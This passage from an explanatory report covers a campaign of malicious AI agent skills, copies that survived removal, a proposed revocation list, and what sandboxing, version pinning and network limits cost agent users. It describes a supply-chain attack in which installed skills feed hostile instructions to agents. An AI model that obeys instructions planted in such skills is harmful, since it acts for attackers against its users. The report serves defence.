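The companies hosting the skills and their repositories removed them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting the skills.sh campaign. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, copies remained in other repositories, on sites that had copied the listing and on users' computers. The attackers had also put the same installation instructions in seven places, so removing one left the others available.

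Faster removal would have made little difference. The campaign had run throughout July, and 12 hours is less than 2% of a month. Most of the installs came before anyone had notified the hosts, so earlier detection would have helped more.

Blocking copies of a harmful skill that users have already installed would require a revocation list, which the Agent Skills standard does not define. Before loading a skill, the harness would compare the skill's fingerprint with a public list of harmful versions and refuse to load any that matched. An attacker could avoid a match by changing one character, but the list would still protect users who had the original version.

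Such a list would also give its operator some power over other people's agents. A mistaken entry could disable a skill that thousands of companies use, and the harness would need regular contact with the operator's server. This power would be much narrower than that of Moltbook's owner, because the operator could only disable skills, not issue new instructions.

### What the restrictions cost users

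Each limit on what a skill can do brings the agent closer to one with a fixed toolset. Suppose the company with the general invoice agent permits one reviewed skill, pins its version, blocks every network address except the mail server and removes the shell. The agent is then close to the first version, which had three functions. It is easier to test and can do less harm, but a new invoice layout may again require a programmer.

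Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), says the fundamental tension in systems such as OpenClaw is that giving them more access makes them more interesting and more dangerous. He adds that people are attracted to their ability to act without supervision, which developers cannot easily make safe.

Restrictions limit some skills much more than others. The meeting-notes skill would work just as well without network access, and so would many others that mainly supply knowledge. In SkillsBench's flood-risk task, most of the skill's benefit seems to have come from naming the right statistical method, which an agent can also apply inside a sandbox. But a skill that monitors someone's inbox and books travel would be far less useful in a sandbox.

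Pinning and signatures control only which version of a skill runs, so these skills lose little functionality. Companies with stable, well-understood tasks can usually accept tighter isolation too. Tighter isolation is harder for someone who uses OpenClaw for whatever comes up during the day, because they can't predict which files and sites the agent will need. They can still give the agent a separate email account and copies of selected files, and connect anything more sensitive only when a task requires it.
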